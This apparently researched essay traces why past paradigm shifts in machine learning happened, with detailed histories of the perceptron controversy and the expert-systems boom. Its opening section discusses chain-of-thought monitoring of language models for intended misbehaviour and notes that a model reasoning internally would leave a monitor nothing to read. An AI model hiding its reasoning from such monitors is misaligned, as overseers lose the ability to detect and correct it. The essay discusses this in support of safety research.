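# What decided past paradigm shifts in machine learning, and what that implies for the safety of a successor

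## What counts as a shift and how to tell what caused it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by learning from examples. It developed within artificial intelligence (AI), a wider field that took shape in the mid-1950s and whose dominant method has changed several times since. Hand-written rules gave way to statistics, statistics to neural networks, and one design of neural network to another. Historians, sociologists and computer scientists disagree about why. Some think the better method won each time. Others give more weight to money, persuasion, the computers that happened to be on the market, or the tests researchers had agreed to use to rank their work.

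The disagreement matters for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems understandable, correctable and faithful to the goals people give them. Much of today's safety work fits one kind of system, the large language model, which learns to continue text and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. For example, when a current model works on a hard problem, it writes out intermediate steps, called its "chain of thought", and a second program can check them for signs of intended misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces this opportunity to the design of the models. Information passes through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text, in one direction only, so a model can carry out a long enough chain of reasoning only by writing steps down and reading them back. A model designed to reason in internal numbers instead would not need to write anything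 down, and the monitor would have nothing to read. A forum writer, 307th, in *307th's Shortform*, thinks people "got lucky" with language models, which could talk long before they could do anything very dangerous. Tests that look only at a system's behaviour would probably carry over to a successor, but methods that depend on readable text might not.

The reasons earlier methods won also affect how much anyone can shape the next one. If merit settled every past shift, the next method will be whichever performs best, and its safety will be a side effect. If funding, hardware and tests mattered a lot, the people who control them have some influence over what kind of system comes next.

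### Rules, networks and compute

Symbolic AI works with explicit symbols and hand-written rules. A symbolic program for medical diagnosis might contain the rule that fever and a stiff neck together suggest meningitis. The program reaches a conclusion by chaining such rules, and a person can read each one.

Instead of such a list, a neural network has many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. As Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, people train these networks rather than program them. To teach a network to tell handwritten digits apart, researchers collect a representative sample of images labeled with the right answers, run the images through the network, and let an algorithm adjust the weights whenever the output is wrong. What the network learns is spread across the weights,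 which are only numbers.

A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of weights. Nearly all the leading ones use the Transformer, a network design from 2017. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means using larger networks, more training data and more compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model.

### Kuhn's paradigms and an engineering field

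Researchers' current use of the word "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes a paradigm in the narrow sense as a piece of work so successful that others take it as their model. It supplies new puzzles, ways of attacking them, and a standard for judging the solutions. Most research is puzzle-solving of this kind, which Kuhn called "normal science". Puzzles that keep resisting solution, which he called anomalies, can pile up until researchers lose confidence in the paradigm. This crisis ends in a revolution if a rival paradigm takes over. The rival brings its own standards, so the two sides share no common measure, a difficulty Kuhn called incommensurability. After a revolution, a problem that the old paradigm had solved may become unsolved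 again.

AI researchers use the term "paradigm shift" freely. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourcing, cites as examples computer vision's move to deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and the practice of steering language models with written prompts. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) counts shifts task by task across its field and finds that they are becoming more frequent. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in the same field, many of whom spoke of a paradigm shift every few years. They described a cycle in which a key paper appears, other researchers apply its method to every task they can, and the easy gains run out. Researchers then turn to the method's flaws until somebody finds a new method. The interviewees disagreed on the size of a shift, and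 on whether building ever-larger models was a new shift or the last stage of an old one.

This differs from Kuhn's account, in which revolutions were rare and deep. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin objected in 1970 that even in the natural sciences, revisions of basic ideas are more common and less dramatic than Kuhn supposed. Shifts may also happen without the crisis that Kuhn thought triggered them. The discovery of DNA's structure transformed biology without a prior crisis, and one engineering method can likewise displace another that is still improving.

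Incommensurability is the hardest part of Kuhn's account to apply to machine learning. Koch and Peterson (2024) observe in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that AI research relies mostly on formal demonstrations of performance, where other sciences rely on peer review and slow consensus. Two programs that transcribe the same recordings do have a common measure, the number of words they get wrong. But researchers had to adopt the habit of measuring systems this way. Senior interviewees told Gururaja and colleagues that before the 1990s people judged a system by whether a demonstration impressed them. So at least one change in the field was a change of standards, as Kuhn described.

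A looser definition suits machine learning better. A paradigm is the method that most researchers in a field build on at a given time, along with its typical problems and standards of success. A paradigm shift happens when a new method replaces the dominant one, and it shows up in papers, funding and deployed systems. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks in the development of today's models, including neural networks in the 1950s and the Transformer in 2017. Its last two entries, training on human ratings (2022) and long written reasoning before an answer (2024), are borderline cases because they changed what language models could do but added to the existing method rather than replacing it.

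### Five candidate causes

Explanations of these shifts draw on five causes, and each ought to leave a different trace.

| Cause | What it means | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | How well a method does a task when rivals get the same data, computing power and tuning effort | The lead survives when outsiders re-run the contest fairly; researchers with no stake in the method switch to it |
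| Funding | Money, posts and equipment from governments, companies and foundations | Support rises before the results do, or rival groups lose theirs before anyone has tested their work |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion about a method's promise or limits that goes beyond the results | People join or abandon a method citing a conclusion that the underlying result does not support |
| Hardware | The fit between a method and the machines and software at hand | An idea that is old on paper starts to work soon after a new kind of machine becomes cheap |
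| Benchmarks | A shared task, dataset and score on which researchers rank methods | Methods that raise the score spread; methods with other virtues fade from the journals |

Merit is the first explanation that comes to mind, particularly for the winners, which is why sociologists of science distrust it. In the 1970s David Bloor, at the University of Edinburgh, set out the Strong Programme. Its best-known rule, the principle of symmetry, is that the same kinds of cause should explain both the beliefs we now hold true and those we now hold false. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, illustrate the rule with X-rays, which exist, and N-rays, which a French physicist announced in 1903 but which don't exist. Under the rule, a historian may not say that physicists accepted X-rays because they are real and N-rays because of vanity or national pride. Pinch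 and Bijker extended the approach from science to technology. Applied to machine learning, the principle means that anyone who blames the early failure of neural networks on money and prestige must also look for money and prestige behind their later success.

Olazaran, whose thesis applies this approach to neural networks, goes further and argues that evidence alone cannot end a dispute, because any experimental result can be read in more than one way. A dispute ends when one side has gathered so many allies and resources that the other can no longer answer. Everyone calls the winning method technically superior only after that, so Olazaran concludes that its superiority is a result of the settlement and cannot have caused it.

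The obvious objection is that some methods work and others do not. Kuhn, who inspired many of the sociologists, derided the idea that only interests and power count, and held that a theory's ability to solve puzzles is nearly always decisive. Bloor's position is milder than its reputation. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes the first tenet of the Strong Programme, which allows that non-social causes also help to produce belief. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), Bloor complains that critics mistook a call for equal curiosity about true and false beliefs for a claim that all beliefs are equally valid.

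Olazaran's stronger version confuses what the parties to a dispute could agree on with what was true. A method can have an advantage before anyone agrees that it does, and that advantage can produce the results that persuade people. People can also disagree about what success means. Klein and Kleinman point out in *The Social Construction of Technology* that different groups may define a "working" technology differently. A hospital that must justify each diagnosis, for example, may reject a program that an engineer would call excellent. Symmetry is still useful as a rule about where to look for causes, but it gives no reason to exclude merit as one of them.

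### Why merit is hard to isolate

The definition of merit requires equal conditions, which are rare. Which method is better can also depend on the machine. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software. She concedes in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that it is hard to tell whether a given idea would have succeeded on different machines. Data raises the same problem, since a method that needs a million examples looks poor when nobody has more than a thousand.

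A recent dispute within the current paradigm concerns optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years, but many papers claimed that their replacements trained a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) ran the same tests on eleven optimizers, including AdamW, using models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights and four ratios of data to model size. Each optimizer's settings were tuned separately, because a setting that works well for one can work very badly for another.

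Most of the reported advantage over AdamW disappeared when AdamW was tuned well. Earlier papers had compared new optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW, and correcting the learning rate alone made it up to twice as fast on a small model. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and for the largest models the lead shrank to about 1.1 times. The ranking also changed with the amount of training data. Muon ranked first when data was modest, but fell behind Soap and Kron when models were trained on eight times the usual amount.

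A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below some of the methods it beat in Wen and colleagues' study. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that the two teams processed different amounts of text between adjustments to the model, which they attribute to equipment. They had 128 of Google's specialised chips, which run efficiently only on large batches, while the other team seems to have used between one and eight graphics processors. So hardware affected how two careful groups ranked the same algorithms in the same year. Separating an algorithm's merit from the effects of hardware is unlikely to be easier for contests in the 1960s or 1990s, which are far less well documented.

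### Four ways to tell the causes apart

To judge whether funding caused a shift, historians can check whether the money came before or after the results. Money that came afterwards cannot explain the results, although it may explain how quickly other researchers followed. Money that came first at least helped, but it did not necessarily decide the matter, since funders talk to researchers and may have backed a method that insiders could already see was promising. The check also depends on dating the results correctly. Olazaran found that the most famous criticism of early neural networks had circulated, and done damage, for several years before the book containing it came out, so a chronology based on the publication date would miss its early effects.

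It also helps to know whether the rivals were compared on a shared test. A shared test makes it harder for the losers to say that nobody looked at their work and leaves less room for rhetoric. Without one, claims of superiority from the time deserve suspicion. But test scores don't show whether the winner started with more data and compute. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning took over through its access to both, without any major intellectual advance, and scores alone can't confirm or refute that. Results also depend on what people chose to measure. Koch and Peterson also argue that benchmarks narrowed the field's attention to predictive accuracy and dropped values such as explainability. The most important limitation for safety is that a method can win every test while being worse at something nobody measured.

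A matched comparison re-runs old and new methods under the same conditions, as Wen and colleagues did. It is the most direct way to measure merit, and it can show that a method won because it was compared with a weak baseline. It cannot show why people switched, because they did not have its results when they chose. For older cases, the experimenter must also decide which conditions to match. Running a method from 1990 on modern chips, with modern tuning tricks, measures how well it works under today's conditions. Results from small models also may not hold for large ones. The new optimizers' lead, for example, shrinks as models grow.

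The remaining check is whether a losing method won later, when conditions had changed. Neural networks are the standard example. By Olazaran's account, their opponents had closed the argument by the end of the 1960s, and it reopened in the late 1980s. A comeback is good evidence that the original verdict depended on its circumstances, and anything that changed in between may explain the reversal. Usually, however, several things changed at once, including the method itself. The networks of the 1980s had a way of training several layers that earlier networks lacked, so their success does not prove that the earlier critics had misjudged the networks of their own time. Comebacks are also a biased sample, because some of the losing methods that nobody picked up again may have deserved better, and we cannot tell which from the historical record.

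## How neural networks lost to symbolic AI, 1958–1972

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, designed the perceptron, the best-known early neural network. Dobson and Mosteirin's *perceptron* (2025) reprints a 1960 answer in which Rosenblatt said the goal was to duplicate human learning, or at least understand it. He thought experiments should settle whether a better way of learning existed.

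The two main neural network groups in the United States besides Rosenblatt's had already moved to other work when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Perceptrons*, a book of mathematical proofs, in 1969. This timing contradicts the usual explanation that the book ended the field. By the time Rosenblatt died in 1971, symbolic AI had most of the money and the computers.

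Much of the evidence comes from Olazaran, who interviewed people from both sides in the United States in autumn 1989, including Minsky, members of the two groups that left, and two former officials of the navy office that had paid for the perceptron. Olazaran also read contract reports, conference papers and press coverage. Rosenblatt and his close colleague, the mathematician David Block, had died by then, so their views are recorded mainly in print.

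### How the perceptron learned

Rosenblatt's first machine, the Mark I, filled a room. It had a "retina" of 400 photocells, which sent signals to 512 association units along fixed wires. The team ran these wires largely at random, because Rosenblatt believed the fine wiring of the brain was random too. Each association unit switched on if enough signals reached it, and sent a signal to the eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Only the connections into the response units could change. Each had a weight, which a small motor adjusted by turning a variable resistor.

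A response unit multiplies each incoming signal v (1 for on, 0 for off) by the weight w of its connection and adds up the results. It fires if the total reaches a threshold, θ:

output = 1 if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

To train the machine, a person shows it a pattern, notes its output o, and compares this with the correct output t. Each weight then changes by

Δw = η(t − o)v

where η is a fixed step size between 0 and 1. If the answer was right, t − o is zero and nothing changes. If the unit stayed silent when it should have fired, every connection that carried a signal gains η, so the same pattern will produce a larger total next time. If the unit fired wrongly, those connections lose η. Connections that carried no signal keep their weights, since they had no part in the mistake. The same rule can adjust the threshold, if one treats it as a weight on an extra input that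 is always on.

In 1960 Rosenblatt published the perceptron convergence theorem. If any setting of a perceptron's weights performs a task, his learning rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights. Minsky did not believe this at first and later admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem covers only tasks for which such a setting exists, and it sets no useful limit on how long the rule will take to find it.

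### What a single layer cannot compute

Take a response unit with just two inputs. It can easily compute AND, which means firing only when both inputs are on. Weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 are enough, since only two signals together reach 1.5. For exclusive-or, or XOR, the unit must fire when exactly one input is on. The weights would have to meet four conditions:

- With neither input on, the unit stays silent: 0 < θ
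- With only the first on, it fires: w₁ ≥ θ
- With only the second on, it fires: w₂ ≥ θ
- With both on, it stays silent: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights works, so training can't help. On a graph, the four input pairs form the corners of a square. A single unit can only divide the square along one straight line, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

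Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The inputs also connect directly to the output unit with weights of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
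|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers knew this long before 1969. J. K. Hawkins used XOR in a 1961 review to illustrate the limits of a single layer, and noted that several layers could compute any logical function. But networks with several layers were hard to train. In the example above, a person chose the hidden unit's weights by hand. The perceptron rule needs a correct answer for every unit it adjusts, and nobody knew how to work out the correct answer for a hidden unit. Trying small changes to the weights helped little, because each unit is either on or off, so a slight change to a hidden weight usually leaves the final output unchanged.

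### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert began their joint study in about 1963. Papert later acknowledged that some hostility lay behind it, along with a belief that work on neural networks was wasting money and research effort.

The XOR argument applies to a response unit alone. A full perceptron can avoid the problem because one of its association units may happen to serve as the hidden unit. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many points of the retina a single association unit would need as input, a number they called the perceptron's order. The design was attractive because it combined many small, local observations at once, and it lost most of that appeal if one unit had to take input from the whole picture.

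Minsky and Papert proved that at least one association unit must look at every point on the retina to compute parity, which means telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even. (XOR is parity for two points.) They also studied connectedness, the task of telling whether a figure is all in one piece. For this task, the number of points that some units must look at grows without limit as the retina grows. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, it would be many hundreds.

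A simpler proof covers perceptrons whose association units each take input from only a small patch of the image. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at either end joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves two pieces again. To classify these figures correctly, the perceptron's total must fall below the threshold with neither change, and each change alone must raise it at least to the threshold. No unit covers both ends, so making both changes adds the two increases and puts the total above the threshold. The perceptron therefore classes a figure in two pieces as connected. The contradiction is the same as for XOR, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs. Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer program can do either task easily, with very little memory.

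These theorems are correct, but they concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert discussed machines with more layers only in a short passage, without proof. They gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and acknowledged that someone might still find a powerful learning theorem. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of university course notes, lists the theorems beside the false conclusions that people drew from them. One was that no neural network can compute XOR. Another was that no method existed for training several layers, when in 1969 it was only true that no efficient method was known.

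Block replied in 1970 that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can tell by looking whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. Failing where people fail counts in favour of a model of the brain, but it is a defect in a machine meant to solve problems. So the two sides disagreed partly about what counted as success, as one would expect from Kuhn's account of paradigms. Block also objected that Rosenblatt's group had always seen the simple perceptron as a first step. That was true, but he acknowledged that work on the later steps had been difficult and that their potential was still mostly unexplored.

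### What the newspapers promised

In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded Rosenblatt, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer, and the simulation correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right of its field 97 times in 100. The *New York Times* reported that the navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

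The demonstration did not support that claim, because the perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on its retina. If Rosenblatt had scattered triangles and squares of similar size across the field, the perceptron could not have distinguished them.

Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he himself had written in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine capable of original ideas. His technical work was more cautious. His main book, published in 1962, lists fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers of a network and how to separate a figure from its background.

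These exaggerations probably made enemies for Rosenblatt, and many later accounts blame them for the backlash against neural networks. But they cannot explain by themselves why only neural networks lost, because symbolic AI was oversold too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though Minsky denied having said it. The article featured a robot from Charles Rosen's group, which had by then switched to symbolic AI. Rosen thought much of the article was rubbish but recalled that it brought the group "a lot of notoriety", and Olazaran thinks it probably helped them get funding.

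### Who paid for what

ONR usually made small grants. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there at the time, put them at $40,000 to $50,000. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), created within the US Defense Department in 1958, could give hundreds of thousands or millions. In the early 1960s it began to concentrate its AI money on a few centres, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Institute of Technology and Stanford University, where the leading researchers favoured the symbolic approach.

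In 1963 ARPA gave MIT 2.2 million dollars for Project MAC, which included Minsky's AI group. That was around fifty times a typical ONR grant, but much of the money went towards a system that let many people share one computer, so the comparison overstates the gap. Still, symbolic researchers experimented by writing programs, so access to a large computer was itself a great advantage. For the ten years from 1964, ARPA supplied about 75 percent of American funding for AI. Koch and Peterson describe government funders in this period as making huge grants with little oversight. The funders had no common test for comparing the two approaches, so ARPA cannot have chosen symbolic AI because it did better on such a test.

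Neural networks had support too. The US Army paid for Rosen's work at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) from April 1960 to January 1966. Rosenblatt's funding is harder to establish. Richard O'Brien, who headed his division at Cornell University, spoke in 1971 of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year that had "melted like summer snow". That is far more than Denicoff's figure for ONR grants, perhaps because it included Rosenblatt's other projects. O'Brien blamed the loss on the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military funding in the 1970 defence budget to research with direct military relevance. But Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before Minsky and Papert's book appeared.

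In 1961 Minsky published the main points of the criticism later made in *Perceptrons*, and the fuller arguments circulated in talks and drafts from about 1965. By then ARPA had been backing symbolic AI for several years, and the army's support for SRI was nearly over.

### What the three groups did next

Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, had worked with the doctoral student Marcian Hoff on a unit called the Adaline. Its learning rule differed slightly from Rosenblatt's in that it measured the error before the threshold turned the total into a yes or no, and made larger corrections for larger errors. Widrow's group combined Adalines into a machine with 1,000 adjustable weights, but could train only its first layer. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in going further. In about 1965 the group still had money, but it left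 this frustrating work for antennas that learned to ignore interference, which needed only a single unit with no threshold. The antenna work was succeeding, and other engineers later used the same rule in modems and to remove echoes from long-distance calls.

The SRI group built the largest of the early machines, Minos, with 6,600 adjustable weights. In one test it had to sort 75 map symbols into 15 kinds. When the projector broke after 75 passes through the set, Minos was still making about five mistakes per pass on symbols it had trained on. By the mid-1960s the money was running out and, as the SRI researcher Nils Nilsson recalled, the group felt it had gone about as far as it could. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. The group then designed Shakey, a mobile robot that used symbols to represent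 its surroundings and plan its actions. Rosen remembered spending up to two years persuading ARPA to pay for it, partly because some of the people the group had to convince disliked perceptrons.

Rosenblatt never gave up perceptrons. His last project, Tobermory, was a machine meant to see, hear and speak, but neither ONR nor ARPA would fund work on the scale he wanted. He also had no security clearance, which Marshall Yovits, the ONR official who had funded the perceptron, attributed to involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War. Alongside Tobermory, Rosenblatt ran experiments on memory in rats and worked on a way to detect planets around other stars. He died in a sailing accident on his 43rd birthday, in July 1971.

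### Why they stopped

Members of both groups that left gave Olazaran the same technical reason, that nobody could train more than one layer. These interviews took place in 1989, three years after backpropagation, a method for training several layers, had revived the field, so hindsight may have led them to blame its absence in the 1960s. But Hawkins had described the problem in 1961, Rosenblatt in 1962 and Nilsson in 1965. The training problem is the best-supported explanation for why these two groups stopped when they did, though it does not explain why so few people worked on it afterwards.

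Another possibility is that no amount of funding or goodwill would have helped, because the hardware of the time could not support a useful network. A conventional program can keep most of its data in cheap storage and pass it piece by piece through one small processor. A neural network uses all its weights each time it produces an answer, so they must all be held in fast memory or built as physical parts. The Mark I needed a motor for each weight. Widrow's group used electroplated resistors about a centimetre long, and SRI used magnetic cores. Yovits thought a large machine would have been pointless before chips with very many components existed.

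A network did not have to be large to be worth building. Several networks that impressed people around 1990 by reading digits, pronouncing written text or playing backgammon had on the order of 10,000 weights, not many more than Minos. Training the backgammon network took about 20 trillion operations. At a million operations a second, a speed that only the fastest computers of the mid-1960s could reach, this would have taken almost eight months. Special circuits might have been much faster. If magnetic cores had adjusted 10,000 weights at once, 10,000 times a second, the same training would have taken a little over two days. This is weak evidence that the project was practical, because nobody built such a machine and the estimate leaves out the circuitry needed to pass corrections back through the layers.

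SRI had no digital computer for simulations until June 1964, so its researchers had to build each design before they could test it, while those at the ARPA-funded centres could write another program. The hardware of the 1960s probably ruled out practical products, but not small experiments on how to train a second layer. Better access to computers would have made those experiments easier to run.

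Results at SRI disappointed during nearly six years of army support, so funding alone does not explain the decision there. Denicoff doubted that more money would have made the difference for Rosenblatt either, though Denicoff had worked for the office that refused it. Money more clearly affected what discouraged researchers could do next. In 1966 a group willing to switch could join a well-funded programme with its own programming language, while Rosenblatt, who wanted to continue, could not pay for a large machine.

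The book came too late to cause these departures, although Minsky's earlier criticism may have contributed. Minsky had been a consultant to SRI, and Rosen remembered the attacks on its perceptron work as fierce. The book probably did more to discourage newcomers. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that it had stopped papers on perceptrons, and that no other significant one had appeared for ten years. A few researchers continued through the 1970s, far from the main centres of AI.

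Researchers in the field disagreed about what Minsky and Papert's proofs meant, according to a 1996 article by Olazaran. Widrow, for example, considered them good mathematics but irrelevant to the more complex networks that the Stanford group was already studying. Olazaran contrasts such views with the official history, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks were a dead end and that AI had to abandon them. A 2020 essay in Triple Ampersand surveys how common the official history remains in commentary on AI.

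Olazaran argues that the official version resulted from the establishment of symbolic AI, with its own leaders and system for distributing resources. The new field gained legitimacy if it had no serious rival. In 1976 two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach. Olazaran's argument convincingly explains how theorems about one layer came to be treated as a verdict on all neural networks, a step the mathematics did not justify. It explains less convincingly why Widrow and the SRI group left. They had tried and failed to train a second layer, and their other work was going better. The later revival of neural networks proved the official verdict wrong, but it did not make their decision to leave in the mid-1960s unreasonable.

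## How expert systems rose and fell, 1973–1993

By the early 1970s symbolic AI had few rivals left, but its best-known programs worked only on very small problems. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for a 1971 thesis, could move blocks around on an imaginary table and discuss them in English. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, reports that Winograd later described the program's famous dialogue as carefully scripted. Larger problems ran into a "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. With ten choices at each step, there are a trillion possible twelve-step plans, far too many for a computer of the time to search.

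Expert systems avoided much of this searching. Their designers gave a program rules about one narrow subject, collected from experts in it. In the 1980s this became the dominant method in AI, and governments and companies spent heavily on it. By the early 1990s most researchers had moved on, without agreeing on a replacement.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. His report, *Artificial Intelligence*, which the council published in 1973, offered to describe "how AI appears to a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion. He thought factory automation had produced real gains and computers had helped psychology and neurology, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). He was much more dismissive of the work, most of it on building robots, that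 was meant to connect the two in a general science of machine intelligence.

*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered him in advance. It also traces his verdict to his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM) goes further, saying that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected to the report itself. Lighthill said he had no earlier acquaintance with the field, and McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* noted that Lighthill cited many authors but no specific papers.

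Many histories blame Lighthill for a collapse in British funding and for doubts among funders abroad. Haigh finds the effect abroad unclear. American funding did come with more conditions after 1973, but Congress had its own reason for imposing them. It feared that the military had too much power over universities and, as in the earlier Mansfield Amendment, insisted on direct military use, this time for research funded by DARPA (formerly ARPA). Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by pushing Michie aside, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

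Whatever the council's motives, Lighthill was right that the combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle. He also observed that work on scientific databases succeeded when people studied the special characteristics of the data. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, had already built a research programme on a similar idea.

### How an expert system works

Feigenbaum's first system, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. His group reported on it in 1968 and concluded that its success depended mainly on how much expert knowledge it contained, and how good that knowledge was. In the 1970s the group applied the lesson to medicine with MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. A rule in the style of MYCIN might read:

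- IF the organism turns purple in a standard staining test
- AND it is round
- AND it grows in chains
- THEN it is probably a streptococcus (certainty 0.7)

Such rules make up the program's knowledge base. A separate part, the inference engine, selects which rules to apply. MYCIN's engine worked backwards from a possible conclusion, such as streptococcus, to the rules that could establish it, and then checked their conditions. Some conditions were the conclusions of other rules, so it checked those rules too, and it asked the doctor for any fact it could not work out. Other systems worked forwards from known facts to their consequences.

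The certainty figure allowed for doubt. If a second rule also supported streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.4, MYCIN closed 40 percent of the remaining gap to full certainty: 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. These figures were experts' judgements, not frequencies measured in real patients.

Because MYCIN's inference engine contained no medical knowledge, the Stanford researchers could remove the system's rules and keep the rest. They called the result EMYCIN. It was a "shell", an empty expert system that a customer could fill with rules about another subject.

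### What the rules cost

Knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, drafted rules, and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, they traced it back through the chain of rules and asked the expert what to change. They had to start again for each new subject. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that MYCIN's 475 rules took 20 person-years, or about 24 rules per person per year.

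Expert systems were also expensive to maintain. The most famous commercial system, XCON, checked customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and worked out how to configure each computer. It began in 1980 with 480 rules, which people had to keep updating as DEC changed its products. Vayre (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence* that this became an ordeal and cost over $2 million a year. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems.

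DEC could still afford this. It estimated that XCON and a related system saved more than 40 million dollars a year. Even at 100,000 dollars each, the 59 staff would have cost only about 6 million. But DEC sold large numbers of complicated, expensive machines. A company with fewer decisions to automate needed the same scarce specialists and had less to gain from them.

Expert systems were also brittle, giving unreliable answers at the edge of their subject. They had no common sense and could not learn from their mistakes. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that they often automated only a small part of a professional's work. Doctors, for instance, spend little of their time on diagnosis. Douglas Lenat, a former student of Feigenbaum's, tried to supply the missing common sense by hand in a project called Cyc. He estimated that this would take 2,000 person-years, after which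 the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules without reaching that point.

### Japan's plan and the American response

Japan's government ran its Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992 and spent more than 50 billion yen (around 400 million dollars) on it. It wanted computers that reasoned with stored knowledge and that people could communicate with in ordinary language. The project built experimental machines that ran logic programs on many processors at once, but industry did not adopt them.

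The project had more influence as a threat. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. He also had a commercial interest, as a co-founder of three companies in the field. Britain responded to the new enthusiasm with the Alvey programme, and Europe with ESPRIT.

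The American programme, Strategic Computing, spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993. DARPA's plan for it, *Strategic Computing* (1983), said that recent advances would let the agency create a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, thought nobody could predict which applications the research would make possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, named some anyway, which helped him sell the programme to Washington, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*. He offered the army a robotic vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the navy software for managing battles.

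All three needed expert systems far larger and faster than any that existed. Those of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 rules a second. DARPA planned for 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second. Faster computers might provide the speed, but writing the rules at MYCIN's pace would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA therefore paid for better shells, hoping for one that would suit almost any subject. Yearly funding for its AI work rose from $14 million to $44 million.

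### How DARPA's managers judged the work

DARPA gave the contracts for general shells to two Californian start-ups connected with Feigenbaum. Teknowledge received $1.8 million, and IntelliCorp, which had begun by selling gene-cloning software, received $1.3 million. Allen Sears, a naval pilot who had retrained as a computer scientist, supervised both companies, though he had little formal training in their speciality.

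About every six months, according to Roland and Shiman, Sears gathered the leaders of his projects, often at a resort, to report to one another. The researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of him, so he learned little from what they said and could learn more by watching them. A confident talk that held the audience's attention was a good sign, while sweating, nervousness or a rambling talk that lost their attention was a bad one. Roland and Shiman think the other researchers' reactions were the best guide a manager had.

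This was a sensible way to find out which projects specialists respected, but a poor way to find out whether a general shell was possible, because everyone in the room depended on the same programme for money. Sears recommended renewing both contracts in 1986, though neither company had made a breakthrough.

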